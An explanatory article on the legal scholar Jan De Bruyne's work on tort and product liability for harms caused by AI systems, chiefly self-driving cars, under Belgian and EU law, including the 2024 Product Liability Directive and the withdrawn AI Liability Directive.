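# Jan De Bruyne on liability for harms caused by AI systems

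## Who is Jan De Bruyne, and what must a victim of an AI accident prove?

Jan De Bruyne is a Belgian legal scholar who studies who is liable when AI systems cause harm, such as when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian or a diagnostic program misses a tumour. De Bruyne is Professor of IT Law at KU Leuven in Belgium and heads its Centre for IT and IP Law (CiTiP). The field is extra-contractual liability, or tort law, which is the duty to compensate someone for harm when the claim does not rest on a contract. Its rules developed around human conduct and products that do not change after they leave the factory. Most of De Bruyne's writing, much of it co-authored, concerns whether victims can still recover compensation under those rules when software caused the harm.

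### From certifiers to self-driving cars

De Bruyne took master's degrees in political science (2008) and law (2012) at Ghent University and, according to the website AI Laws, stayed on as an assistant in comparative and private law. De Bruyne's doctorate, completed in September 2018, dealt with the liability of third-party certifiers, independent bodies that attest that a product, service or system meets set requirements. *Jan De Bruyne*, a profile page at Singapore Management University, traces the interest in AI to that research. This is consistent with an article De Bruyne and J. Tanghe published in a Belgian law journal in 2017, a year before the thesis defence, on who pays for damage caused by autonomous vehicles.

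De Bruyne held a postdoctoral post on robots and tort law at Ghent from October 2018 to October 2020, and moved to CiTiP, a centre in Leuven, in October 2019, before that post ended. Leiden University's *Jan de Bruyne* also lists a one-day-a-week assistant professorship there from February 2022. *Jan De Bruyne* on researchportal.be, the Flemish research portal, lists De Bruyne as head of CiTiP since January 2024.

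De Bruyne's broadest work of these years is a book he edited with Cedric Vanleenhove of Ghent University, in which specialists examine, field by field, what AI systems change in Belgian law. The first edition, De Bruyne and Vanleenhove (2021), *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, ranged from contracts, insurance and tax to arbitration and autonomous weapons. The second, De Bruyne and Vanleenhove (2023), has twenty chapters and about 700 pages, with new chapters on media law and competition law. De Bruyne and Vanleenhove explain in its foreword that they favoured topics scholars and policymakers were already discussing. De Bruyne also edited two volumes in Dutch, one on the social impact of autonomous vehicles (2020) and one on AI and society (2021).

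De Bruyne wrote the book's tort chapter with Elias Van Gool and Thomas Gils. They examine whether existing Belgian tort law suits systems that act autonomously and whose workings are hard to inspect. They start with liability for fault, followed by liability for defective products and a Belgian rule that makes the custodian of a defective thing liable. They then discuss damage and causation, which are at issue in every claim. The last topic, which takes up about two of some fifty pages, is whether to give AI systems legal personality so that the system itself could owe compensation. They are probably more interested in the people and companies that the law can already hold liable.

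Some of De Bruyne's work is for readers outside law faculties. In 2019 he also became a senior researcher at the Flemish Knowledge Centre for Data and Society, which joins CiTiP with research groups in Brussels and Ghent. According to *Knowledge Centre for Data and Society* (2025), its entry in the OECD's register of AI policies, the Flemish government funds the Centre to help companies, policymakers, regulators and citizens benefit from AI. In 2020 the Centre and De Bruyne produced a short public brief on self-driving car crashes. The brief sorts the legal questions by whom a victim might sue: the driver, the car manufacturer, the software publisher, or someone else, such as the custodian of the software.

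The Centre also runs policy prototyping exercises, in which the people a rule will affect try it out and report where it fails. A call for participants reproduced by lightnews.app (2025) concerns the article of the AI Act that governs agreements between providers of high-risk AI systems and their suppliers. The Act, an EU regulation in force since August 2024, sets safety and other duties for AI systems according to their risk. The Centre was looking for providers, suppliers and lawyers with experience of drafting IT contracts to study the minimum required content of these agreements. SMU lists De Bruyne's involvement in the adoption of UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, a non-binding text that its member states approved in 2021.

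### What the victim has to prove

Suppose a self-driving car runs a red light in Ghent and knocks down a cyclist, who breaks a leg. The cyclist has no contract with the owner or the manufacturer, so the claim is in tort.

Under fault-based liability, the cyclist must prove wrongful conduct, damage, and a causal link between them. The hospital bill proves the damage. With an ordinary car, wrongful conduct would also be easy to prove because the driver broke the traffic code, but here the person in the front seat did nothing. De Bruyne and Vanleenhove (2018), in *The Rise of Self-Driving Cars*, found it uncertain who the "driver" of such a vehicle is and whether that person is responsible for an offence the vehicle commits. According to them, the Belgian Highway Code still required every vehicle to have a driver who keeps it under control at all times. A court could therefore blame the person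 in the seat for failing to step in, though this is harder to justify the less the car needs anyone to watch the road. The cyclist might instead find that the owner had skipped a software update, but causation would then be hard to prove because the cyclist must show that the updated car would have stopped.

Under strict liability, the cyclist does not have to prove wrongful conduct, but must still prove damage, causation and whatever else the particular regime requires. In a claim against the manufacturer under the 1985 Product Liability Directive, or the 2024 directive that replaces it, the cyclist must prove a defect, meaning that the product was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A car that drives through a red light looks defective. It is much less clear that a car is defective if it collides with someone in fog at a speed that a careful human might also have chosen. De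 Bruyne and Vanleenhove expected traffic cases to move from fault towards strict liability, with victims turning to the producer of the car or of the software, and they doubted that the existing strict regimes would apply smoothly.

This matters because the person who makes a claim ordinarily bears the burden of proof, meaning that they must prove the facts it depends on and lose if they cannot. If nobody can establish why the car failed to stop, the cyclist's liability claim may fail. In Belgium, the cyclist would still be compensated for the broken leg, because an act of 1989 requires the insurer of a motor vehicle involved in a traffic accident to compensate cyclists, pedestrians and passengers for bodily injury, whoever is liable. Liability still determines who pays for the bicycle, and an insurer that wants to recover its money from the manufacturer faces the same problem of proof.

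The way such a car works shows how hard it can be to establish the cause of an accident. De Bruyne and Vanleenhove divide driving into five stages. The car first works out where it is, using satellite positioning, digital maps and lidar, which locates objects with laser beams. It then gathers data about its surroundings. Radar reaches further than lidar and measures speed better but places objects less precisely, and cameras detect colour, which the car needs in order to read traffic lights. Software interprets the data and then decides what to do, and finally the car carries out the decision. Someone watching the Ghent accident from the pavement could not tell whether the map lacked the junction, the camera failed, the software misread a good image or drew the wrong conclusion from a correct reading, or the brakes did not respond.

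The 2018 article mentions two crashes that involved different kinds of error. A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white trailer against the bright sky, with fatal results. In February 2016, a Google car hit a bus after misjudging what the bus would do, because its software did not account for long vehicles being less inclined to give way.

A different company may handle each stage. Data suppliers, the owner, the user and perhaps a public authority are also involved, and each party can blame another. The defendants usually hold the records that would settle the matter, and the cyclist needs an expert to read them. Even full access may not be enough, because a system that learned its behaviour from data may not contain a reason that an expert can extract. For example, a medical program that gives a wrong diagnosis may show no malfunction on which to build a case.

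Systems that keep learning after sale create a further difficulty. The car that hit the cyclist may no longer behave as it did when it left the factory, and it is debatable whether an unforeseen change in its behaviour counts as a defect. Under the 1985 directive, a producer is also not liable if it shows that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market.

An expert group that advised the European Commission concluded in 2019 that national liability rules give victims at least basic protection against harm by new digital technologies. But it worried that some claims that deserve to succeed would fail because the technologies are complex, opaque and self-learning. Someone injured by a robot would then be worse off than someone injured in the same way by an ordinary machine. That is hard to justify and might also discourage people from using the technology.

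Legislators can make the victim's case easier to prove without dropping any of its requirements. They can let a court order the manufacturer to disclose its data. They can reverse the burden of proof, so that the manufacturer loses if the cause stays unknown. Or they can create a rebuttable presumption, a fact that the court accepts as true unless the other side disproves it. The cyclist then proves something manageable, such as an obvious malfunction, and the court infers the defect. The 2024 directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, relies on disclosure and presumptions.

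### Which country's law applies

That directive covers only claims over defective products. Most other liability law is national, so each EU state decides what counts as fault or a cause and how much proof a court needs. Belgium's rules have been in Book 6 of its new Civil Code since January 2025. The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove. It later withdrew the proposal, which would have left the definition of fault largely to the member states. Even the shared product rules contain words such as "relevant" and "proportionate", which judges in each country will interpret according to their own traditions.

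A cyclist in Ghent and a cyclist in Munich with the same injury may therefore have different claims, so an accident that involves both countries raises the question of which law governs. Such cross-border cases are more common than they might seem. If two Croatian cars collide in Zagreb and an owner sues the Swedish producer of the software, the case has a cross-border element.

Before reaching fault or defect, a judge must decide which country's courts may hear the case and which country's law applies. De Bruyne and Vanleenhove devoted their 2018 article to these two questions. They found no jurisdiction rule that self-driving cars would disrupt. Under the EU's Brussels Ibis regulation, a victim can sue a defendant from the EU in the defendant's home state. In tort cases the victim can also sue where the damage occurred or where the event that caused it took place, which for a defective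 product is the place of manufacture. In one of their examples, a camera malfunction causes a Frenchman's self-driving car, built in Ghent by a Swedish company, to run into the back of a Croatian's car in Berlin. The Croatian can sue the owner in France or Berlin and the manufacturer in Sweden, Berlin or Ghent, and can sue the owner's liability insurer directly in Croatia.

The national law that applies to a claim can depend on which EU country the victim sues in. Another regulation, Rome II, is meant to prevent this by leading every court in the EU to the same national law. For most torts, it selects the law of the country where the damage occurs, or of the country where both parties live if they live in the same one. But Rome II gives way to older treaties that also have members outside the EU, including two Hague conventions. When the article appeared, thirteen EU states, among them Belgium,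 France and Spain, applied the 1971 convention on traffic accidents, and seven applied the 1973 convention on products liability.

De Bruyne and Vanleenhove illustrate the effect with a trip to Munich. A lives in France and owns a self-driving car registered there. B, a passenger who lives in Spain, is injured when the car malfunctions and hits a wall, and sues A. A French court follows the 1971 convention, under which the law of the country of registration governs a claim by a passenger who lives outside the country of the accident, so French law applies. A German court follows Rome II and applies German law, because A and B live in different countries and the damage happened in Germany. B can therefore choose which law applies by deciding where to sue.

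Lawyers call this forum shopping, often with disapproval. The authors leave open whether anyone should fight it and object chiefly to the loss of predictability. They note that the same split affects every traffic accident and that autonomous vehicles only enlarge it. They discuss two solutions. The EU could add a rule on traffic accidents to Rome II that copies the convention's criteria, so it would no longer matter which text a court followed. Or Rome II could take precedence whenever everyone involved lives in the EU, but that would mean renegotiating the scope of the convention. The first looks more practical, since the EU could do it alone.

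The rules diverge differently for claims against manufacturers. Suppose the cyclist lives in Spain, is on holiday in Lyon when the accident happens, and sues the car's Swedish manufacturer, which sells the model across Europe. A Swedish court would follow Rome II and ordinarily apply Spanish law, because the victim lives in Spain and the model is on sale there. A French court would follow the 1973 convention, under which the law of the victim's home country applies only if the manufacturer has its principal place of business there or the victim acquired the product there. Neither is true here, since the manufacturer is Swedish and the cyclist was a bystander who had not acquired the car. The convention sets similar conditions for applying the law of the place of injury, and this case meets none of them. The French court would therefore apply Swedish law, unless the cyclist chose to rely on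 French law.

De Bruyne and Vanleenhove thought this second split was less serious in practice, because fewer EU states belong to the products convention and because the 1985 directive had already brought national product rules closer together. They expected it to matter more as self-driving cars lead victims to sue producers instead of drivers.

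## When is the person who uses, runs or builds an AI system at fault?

Fault-based liability depends on what a person did or failed to do, so a court hearing a claim over a self-driving car must consider how much the person inside could still do. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in the EU*, a lecture from about 2020, De Bruyne distinguishes three situations: the user controls the car, only supervises it with the power to overrule it, or has no control at all. De Bruyne sees difficulties for fault-based liability only when the user supervises.

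If the user controls the car, the ordinary rules for drivers apply. If the user cannot intervene, there is no conduct to blame, and the victim has to find another defendant. The law is clear in both cases, but not when the user supervises the car. It is then uncertain who counts as the driver, and De Bruyne asks whether a supervisor could plead force majeure, the defence that an event made it impossible to obey the rule. Negligence is also hard to establish, because a supervisor may be careless by braking too late or by grabbing the wheel when the car had the situation under control. To choose correctly, they would have to predict what the software was about to do.

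These cases may be common for a long time. In *Liability for Damage Caused by Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), De Bruyne and Tanghe expected autonomous cars to share the road with ordinary ones during a long transition, and accidents to arise from the interaction between humans and software. In *Merging self-driving cars with the Law*, De Bruyne and Werbrouck share the expectation that claims will shift towards producers as cars grow more autonomous. In *Autonomous Vehicles and Civil Liability in Belgium* (2024), Dheu, De Bruyne and colleagues observe that without a special regime for these vehicles, victims have to rely on existing Belgian law.

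### Fault under Book 6

Under Book 6 of the Belgian Civil Code, a person commits a fault by breaking a legal rule that requires or forbids specific behaviour, or by falling short of the general standard of care, which is what a cautious and reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. Book 6 lists criteria that a court may use to apply this standard, including whether the damage was reasonably foreseeable, the cost of preventing it, the state of technology at the time, and good professional practice. The drafters expected the list to help courts with problems that new technology creates, but they mention AI only once in their explanatory documents, in a remark about revising the product liability rules.

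The standard is easier to apply to someone who uses an AI system than to a company that builds or runs one. A user might be negligent for sending a self-driving car out in extreme weather that it was not trained to handle. An American judge, P. Kevin Castel, fined lawyers who had filed court papers with citations that ChatGPT invented. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but the lawyers still had to check their filings. It is much harder to say what would have been reasonable for a "backend operator", a company that defines a system's features and supports it while others use it. A court would have to judge the company's care across code, datasets, network connections and components from other suppliers, and the victim may not know which precautions it took.

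Belgian scholars disagree about how the foreseeability criterion applies to AI. A person is negligent only if they could have foreseen that their conduct might cause some damage, although they need not have foreseen the exact injury or victim. Some scholars think this protects the people behind an AI system, because nobody can predict what an opaque and autonomous system will do. Others think a company has foreseen enough if it supplies a system knowing that it may later develop harmful behaviour. The second reading fits better with the rule that the exact damage need not be foreseeable. It also makes foreseeability easy to prove against almost any provider of a self-learning system, so most of the argument would be about whether the provider took reasonable precautions.

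The same disagreement affects force majeure. Under Book 6, a court considers whether the event was unforeseeable or unavoidable, but the defence strictly requires neither. Suppose a car runs a red light although its programming includes the traffic rules. The person supervising it could compare this to a sudden heart attack at the wheel, which they could not have foreseen and did not intend. The provider of an opaque system might try the same defence. If it succeeded, a company would be better protected the less it understood its own product, which would be strange. But the defence fails if the defendant's own fault made compliance impossible, and a court could apply that exception to a provider that released a system without adequate testing.

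Belgian law also used to require that the wrongdoer acted freely and could judge the consequences of their conduct. Book 6 no longer mentions this subjective element. Kruithof, a Belgian tort scholar, doubts that much has changed, because defendants can still invoke force majeure or excusable mistake to avoid liability for conduct that the law cannot attribute to them.

### Why obeying the AI Act may not be enough

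The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control the quality of their data, make human oversight possible, keep logs and correct faults. A provider that does all this may still be at fault, because Belgian courts in other fields have not accepted that following the rules is enough to show care. A contractor with a demolition permit still had to take precautions that the permit did not mention. The Court of Cassation, Belgium's highest civil court, held that railway companies building unguarded level crossings must meet their duty of care as well as the regulations.

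The cost of further precautions limits what a court can require. A company that sells a tool for detecting cancer in medical images could add a second AI model to check the first, or have a doctor review every image. If the company has complied with the AI Act and the industry's testing standards, and the extra checks would be expensive and prevent few errors, a court may well find no fault. Fault also depends on the state of technology. A hospital is not at fault merely because it lacked equipment that was not yet common, but a Belgian hospital was liable when an outdated heating pad without a proper thermostat burned a child. It will be harder to say when an AI system is outdated, because AI systems change quickly.

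If a provision of the AI Act prescribes specific behaviour, breaching it is automatically a fault unless the defendant has a ground of exemption. But many of the Act's duties are less precise. Deployers of high-risk systems, for example, must take "appropriate" measures to follow the instructions for use. To decide what was appropriate, a judge has to ask what a reasonable person would have done. The judge can consult the EU's ethics guidelines for AI and its code of practice for general-purpose models as evidence of good professional practice, although these voluntary texts are not directly binding.

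### Causation and proportional liability

Under the "but for" test, the basic test of causation in Book 6, a fault caused the damage if the damage would not have occurred in the same way without it. The court imagines that the defendant had acted lawfully and leaves everything else unchanged. This test can be difficult to apply to AI. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells people that a man killed his partner. The statement clearly harms his reputation, but he must show that it would not have appeared if the developer had taken proper care, and a careful developer's chatbot might have produced it too.

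The test can also make liability too broad. Belgian law traditionally treats every necessary condition as an equal cause, however small its part in the events. If the owner of a self-driving car ignores a software update and the car then causes a crash that releases toxic substances into a river, the owner could be liable for the pollution. Book 6 now has an exception for cases where the link between the act and the damage is so remote that it would be manifestly unreasonable to hold the person liable. The court considers in particular whether the damage was an unlikely result of the act and whether the act contributed meaningfully to it. An owner who leaves the keys in a car would not be liable for an accident that a thief causes with it. The exception could also protect a junior analyst who enters slightly wrong figures into a trading model that disrupts a market months later, after other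 teams have changed it many times.

*The Reform of Belgian Tort Law*, an article in the *European Review of Private Law*, notes that foreseeability is also important in this exception. A defendant who fails to convince the court that there was no fault because the damage was too unpredictable may therefore repeat much of the argument under causation. The word "manifestly" should limit the exception to extreme cases, but the legislator did not explain how to apply the two criteria.

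Article 6.22, on proportional liability, is probably more useful to victims. For example, a hospital uses a self-learning AI system to decide which emergency patients to treat first. The system ranks a critically ill patient too low, so treatment comes late and the patient suffers a loss of €100,000. The hospital was at fault for failing to monitor the rankings, but proper monitoring might also have missed the error. Under a strict "but for" test, the patient would recover nothing. Under article 6.22, the patient receives compensation in proportion to the likelihood that the fault caused the loss. If a court put that likelihood at 40%, the hospital would owe €40,000.

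The article sets no minimum percentage, but the likelihood must rest on more than assumptions. Belgian courts could already reach similar results by compensating a victim for the loss of a chance. The patient must still prove that the hospital was at fault. An expert may also struggle to justify a likelihood of 40% rather than 20% when the system has changed its own decision rules.

Article 6.23 applies when several people are responsible for similar acts that each exposed the victim to the risk, and nobody can establish which act caused the damage. Each person is then liable in proportion to the likelihood that their act was the cause, unless they prove that it was not. This could help a pedestrian whom a self-driving car fails to recognise, when the error might lie in the algorithm, the sensors or the training data. It is less certain that a court would regard a programming error and an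 owner's failure to install an update as "similar" acts.

### From strict liability for operators to easier proof of fault

In October 2020, the European Parliament proposed a more radical solution, under which operators of high-risk AI systems would be strictly liable. For all other systems, liability would still depend on fault, but the operator would have to disprove it. The operator could do so by showing either that the system was activated without its knowledge despite reasonable precautions, or that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and regularly installed updates. If the hospital's system counted as high-risk, the patient would not need to discuss monitoring. Otherwise, the hospital would have to prove that it had monitored the system.

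De Bruyne was more cautious in the lecture from about the same time, and thought that small changes to existing law might sometimes be enough, with additional requirements for high-risk applications. The Commission did not take up Parliament's strict liability. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed on 28 September 2022, dealt only with fault-based claims. Schollaert and De Bruyne (2023), in *Voorstel Richtlijn AI-aansprakelijkheid*, an analysis from a Belgian perspective, note that the proposal only provided for a review of strict liability five years after the deadline for national implementation.

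The first of the directive's two main tools let a court order a provider or deployer to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system that might have caused the damage. The claimant first had to show that the claim was plausible, and the court had to limit the order to what was necessary and proportionate, taking account of trade secrets. If the defendant disobeyed, the court would presume the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove.

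The other tool was a rebuttable presumption of causation, which applied under three conditions:

1. The claimant proved the defendant's fault, or the court presumed it because the defendant had withheld evidence.
2. It was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one.
3. The claimant proved that this output or failure caused the damage.

In the hospital case, the patient would have to prove that the hospital should have monitored the system and that the low ranking led to the injury. If the lack of monitoring probably influenced the ranking, the court would presume that it did. The patient could then recover €100,000 instead of the €40,000 in the illustration, unless the hospital disproved the link. For high-risk systems, the hospital could also avoid the presumption by showing that the patient had reasonable access to enough evidence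 and expertise to prove causation.

### Objections to the directive

This example assumes that the ranking itself determined the order of treatment. If a nurse had read it as advice and then decided, the directive would not have applied. The Commission reasoned that causation is no harder to prove when a human makes the decision. Schollaert and De Bruyne disagree. They give the example of a car that wrongly shows that the road is not frozen, so the driver keeps going at the same speed and causes an accident. Because the system only gave information, the victim would get no help from the directive. Schollaert and De Bruyne think this would give drivers little reason to question such advice, and the German legal scholar Philipp Hacker shares their concern. They want the directive to cover both situations.

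Schollaert and De Bruyne's most technical objection is to the proposal's definition of "duty of care" as a standard of conduct that national or EU law requires in order to avoid damage to legally recognised interests. They argue that the Commission implicitly defined fault at European level for the first time, although it had promised to leave that definition to the member states. The definition also fits badly with Belgian law because it seems to mix up two things that Belgian law distinguishes, breaking a specific rule and falling short of the general standard of care.

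*Tort Liability and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, takes the objection further. Belgian lawyers commonly treat the general standard of care as a yardstick for judging conduct, not as a separate, pre-existing duty. The directive appeared to equate fault with breach of such a duty. It also left unclear whether the claimant had to show that the damage was foreseeable, as Belgian law requires for a breach of the standard of care, and whether fault included the subjective element that Belgian law still had at the time. These questions mattered because the claimant had to establish fault before the presumption of causation could apply. Book 6 has since removed the subjective element, at least formally, but keeps the standard of care as a yardstick.

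Schollaert and De Bruyne also warn that victims could receive unequal treatment depending on the member state in which they sue, a point they credit to an October 2022 working paper by De Bruyne, Orian Dheu and Charlotte Ducuing. In 2023, the same three scholars published a longer evaluation of the directive and the revised product liability rules, *The European Commission's approach to extra-contractual liability and AI*. The risk of unequal treatment came from leaving fault, damage and much of causation to national law. Defining them in the directive would have reduced that risk, but would have conflicted with more national doctrines.

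Hacker (2022) called the EU's approach half-hearted and proposed wider rules with clear limits. Consumers would generally be liable only for ordinary fault, and the liability rules for high-risk systems would apply to general-purpose AI models only when someone deploys them for a high-risk use. The proposal also includes a comprehensive set of safe harbours, conditions under which a company can be sure it is not liable, to encourage innovation. Schollaert and De Bruyne share some of Hacker's criticism of the directive's scope, but they focus more on making the directive work within Belgian tort law.

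### The withdrawal and what remains

The Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025, citing a lack of agreement among stakeholders, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The EU now has no harmonised rules on fault-based liability for AI.

The strongest reason to regret the AI Liability Directive's withdrawal is that the 2024 Product Liability Directive covers only some kinds of damage, chiefly personal injury and damage to private property or data. It does not compensate someone who loses a job opportunity because recruitment software discriminates. The AI Liability Directive could have helped that person prove a claim under national law. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* describes the directive's aim as giving victims of AI the same avenues for redress as victims of any other harm. In Belgium, the rejected applicant now depends on Book 6, which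 is unclear about whether infringing a person's rights is a fault or a form of damage. The applicant must still prove what loss followed from the infringement if it is a fault, or find a fault that caused it if it is damage.

Some critics thought the directive was not worth saving. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, recommends strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. The law firm DDG reports that the study found the withdrawn directive procedurally complex and vague in substance, with concepts that conflicted with national doctrines of fault. These criticisms resemble the Belgian objection, but Bertolini concludes that the EU should move away from fault, while Schollaert and De Bruyne proposed to widen the directive and hoped their analysis would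 help the legislator improve it.

Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, would still keep fault-based liability and help victims through transparency duties and disclosure of evidence. Wu is warier of safe harbours than Hacker, and argues that providers should not automatically escape liability even when a user's conduct directly caused the harm. Wu would make an exception for non-commercial, fully open-source systems.

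The withdrawal probably matters less for causation in Belgium than elsewhere, because article 6.22 can give victims partial compensation when the cause is uncertain. But the article does not give them the evidence they need to prove a fault. National judges will have to decide what a reasonable provider should have foreseen, which precautions were worth their cost and how likely a fault is to have influenced a system's output. *Tort Liability and Artificial Intelligence* therefore calls for judges, especially in tort cases, who understand how AI works and what risks it creates. Outside experts can explain a system to the court, but a judge who cannot follow them has little basis for choosing between experts who disagree.

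## When is the producer liable for a defective AI product?

If nobody in the car was at fault, the injured cyclist can still claim against the producer, who is strictly liable for damage that a defect in its product causes. De Bruyne and Werbrouck expected more victims to claim against producers as drivers' mistakes cause fewer accidents, and also because manufacturers of cars and software are "deep-pocket" defendants, who can afford to pay.

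In the lecture on regulating AI, De Bruyne also argues from law and economics that the software producer is the "cheapest-cost avoider", the party that can prevent accidents at the lowest cost. It has the information, expertise and resources to make the car safer. A passenger could have prevented the Ghent accident only by watching the road for the whole journey, which defeats the purpose of the car. The producer can correct the error once and send the correction to every car. A producer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to make any correction that costs less than the harm it prevents. The argument is weaker where the producer has little influence, for example because the owner refuses to install the correction.

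In *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, Wagner (2024) similarly argues that liability should fall on whoever controls a risk, and that in a self-driving car control passes from the driver to the manufacturer. Wagner, a professor of private law in Berlin, therefore thinks the EU was right to reform product liability instead of writing new rules for users. But liability can also delay a technology that might save lives. De Bruyne and Werbrouck cite the legal scholar Maurice Schellekens's warning about this "chilling effect" and argue that liability rules may determine whether and how fast producers introduce self-driving cars.

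### Is software a product?

The 1985 directive covered "movables" and specified that these included electricity. Some lawyers inferred that other intangible things were excluded, since the drafters would otherwise not have needed to mention electricity. Others took electricity as an example of how broad the term was. Some considered software a service, while others considered it a product when it came on a physical medium such as a disc. Wagner never found the argument about discs convincing, and downloads have made it useless. The EU's Court of Justice rejected similar reasoning in the 2021 *Krone* case, where it held that wrong health advice printed in a newspaper was not a product, even though the newspaper itself was tangible.

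De Bruyne and Tanghe concluded in 2017 that the directive did cover software. This was harder to argue in Belgium, where the statute mentions only tangible goods. But according to the Belgian report of the Association Henri Capitant (2025), a society of civil lawyers, recent scholars do not seem to dispute that the product rules apply to AI products. The cyclist could avoid the problem by suing the carmaker, because a car is tangible and its software is a component. The problem was more serious for someone harmed by a downloaded app.

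Under Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software is a product, whether the customer downloads it, runs it in the cloud or subscribes to it. A digital service that a product needs for one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, can count as a component. Under Article 8, the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product, so the cyclist can sue both the software company and the carmaker. Article 2 exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that sells a package containing such code is liable for the whole package.

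### How much safety can the public expect?

Courts applying the 1985 directive decided how much safety a person was entitled to expect by considering all the circumstances, including how the producer presented the product, its reasonable use and when it went on the market. In his lecture, De Bruyne calls this criterion broad, vague and difficult to apply to innovative products. Carmakers who advertise their cars as safer than human drivers also raise the expectations against which a court will judge those cars.

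De Bruyne and Tanghe warned that the test comes close to requiring absolute safety. People who no longer watch the road expect the car not to hit anyone, so almost any collision would fall short of their expectations. In the lecture, De Bruyne repeats the warning and adds that such large liability risks could hold back the technology. De Bruyne proposes a risk-utility test, under which a producer is liable only if the product's social benefits don't justify its safety risks.

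The choice between a risk-utility test and an expectations test can decide whether a self-driving car that hits someone in fog is defective. Suppose a better radar would have prevented the collision, and fitting it to 10,000 cars would cost €200 each, or €2 million in total. If the radar would prevent one accident causing €1 million of damage, a court applying a risk-utility test would probably find no defect. If it would prevent three such accidents, saving €3 million, the car without it would probably be defective. Under an expectations test, a court could find a defect in either case, because the public expects a self-driving car to cope with fog. The risk-utility test has drawbacks for victims because it closely resembles negligence and requires someone to produce figures like these.

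Wagner accepts the resemblance to negligence. He thinks a court cannot know how much safety the public is entitled to without comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Germany's highest civil court has interpreted design defects in this way, while France's Cour de cassation refused to weigh risks against benefits for medicines. Book 6 adopts the expectations test for the separate liability of the custodian of a defective thing, because the test had rarely caused problems in product cases.

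Article 7 of the 2024 directive keeps the expectations test, so the legislator did not adopt De Bruyne's proposal, at least not openly. A product is now also defective if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires. The court must consider, among other things, the product's ability to keep learning, its interaction with other products, its cybersecurity and the needs of its intended users. A warning alone does not make a defective product safe, so a carmaker could not escape liability by warning that the car sometimes fails to detect pedestrians. A product is not defective merely because a better one appears later.

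The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) treats the weighing of costs and benefits as an open question until the Court of Justice decides it. The Institute, a non-profit body that works on European law reform, agrees that the law does not require absolute safety and regards some software errors as unavoidable. But it suggests a reading more favourable to victims than Wagner's. The claimant would have to show only that the product posed a risk people could reasonably expect it not to pose, not that better code was possible.

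### Defects that appear after the sale

Under the 1985 directive, producers had a defence if the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence was based on the assumption that producers lose control of their products when they sell them. In a lecture, De Bruyne identifies software updates and self-learning as problems for this defence. An update three years after the sale could make a safe car misread traffic lights, and the producer could reply that the car was safe when it left the factory.

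Article 11(2) of the 2024 directive removes the defence where the defect is due to software, an update, a related service or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, or where the manufacturer failed to supply an update the product needed to stay safe. If the manufacturer keeps control after the sale, the court can assess the product's safety as of when that control ended, which for a connected car may be many years later. The European Law Institute expects the manufacturer to remain liable for most defects that a system acquires by learning, since these typically result from the system's design.

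According to one of the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, the directive creates no obligation to provide updates. Wagner finds this a mystery, because a manufacturer that must pay for accidents if it does not update in effect has a duty to update. The owner still cannot use the directive to demand an update, only to claim compensation. If the manufacturer supplies a safety update and the owner does not install it, the manufacturer is not liable for its absence. The cyclist could then sue the owner, either for fault or under Book 6, which makes the custodian of a defective thing strictly liable. The law presumes that the owner is the custodian.

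Manufacturers also keep the development-risk defence, which applies if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the manufacturer controlled the product. Manufacturers of opaque systems will probably invoke it. They should not succeed merely by showing that they did not understand their own system, because the defence depends on what was discoverable, not on what the manufacturer knew.

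### The ten-year limit and the brakes from 2018

De Bruyne and Werbrouck thought the debate about software and defects had drawn attention away from the 1985 directive's time limits. Under the directive, a victim had three years to sue from when they learned, or could have learned, of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity. The right to claim also expired ten years after the producer put the product into circulation, even if the accident had not happened by then.

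In their example, someone buys a self-driving car in 2018. The producer updates its software in 2027, and in 2036 the original brakes fail and cause damage. Whether the victim has a claim depends on whether the update turned the car into a new product. The Commission's 2016 guide to EU product rules compared updates to maintenance unless they might affect the product's compliance with the applicable requirements. De Bruyne and Werbrouck conclude that whether the car is a new product depends on how far the update changed its "traffic behaviour".

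If the updated car is a new product, a new ten-year period runs until 2037 and the victim can claim. The producer is then liable for brakes that it put into circulation eighteen years earlier and has not changed since. If the car is not a new product, the right to claim expired in 2028, eight years before the accident. De Bruyne and Werbrouck object to this outcome too. They put the average age of cars at twelve to fifteen years, so many self-driving cars would still be on the road after their producer's liability had ended.

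The 2024 directive applies only to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, so the example has to move forward by ten years: a car sold in 2028, an update in 2037 and an accident in 2046. Article 17 keeps the ten-year period but restarts it after a "substantial modification". Product safety law decides what is substantial if it sets a threshold. Otherwise, Article 4(18) has two conditions:

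1. The modification changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
2. It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk.

A routine security update in 2037 would meet neither condition, so the claim would have expired in 2038. An update that let the car drive without supervision for the first time might meet both, and the period would then run until 2047. A manufacturer that had planned this feature from the start could argue that it had foreseen the change in its risk assessment. Article 16 also allows three years from when the victim knew or should have known the relevant facts, but someone injured in 2046 would have to start proceedings before the ten-year period ends in 2047.

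The directive makes it clearer when the period restarts, but it still allows both results that De Bruyne and Werbrouck criticised. A manufacturer that substantially modifies its own car can still be liable for very old brakes. If an independent company modifies the car outside the manufacturer's control, Article 8 treats that company as a manufacturer, but Article 11 exempts it from liability for parts that the modification did not affect. Cars without a substantial modification still outlast the ten-year period. The directive extends that period to 25 years only for personal injuries that take a long time to appear, so the extension would not help a cyclist with a broken leg.

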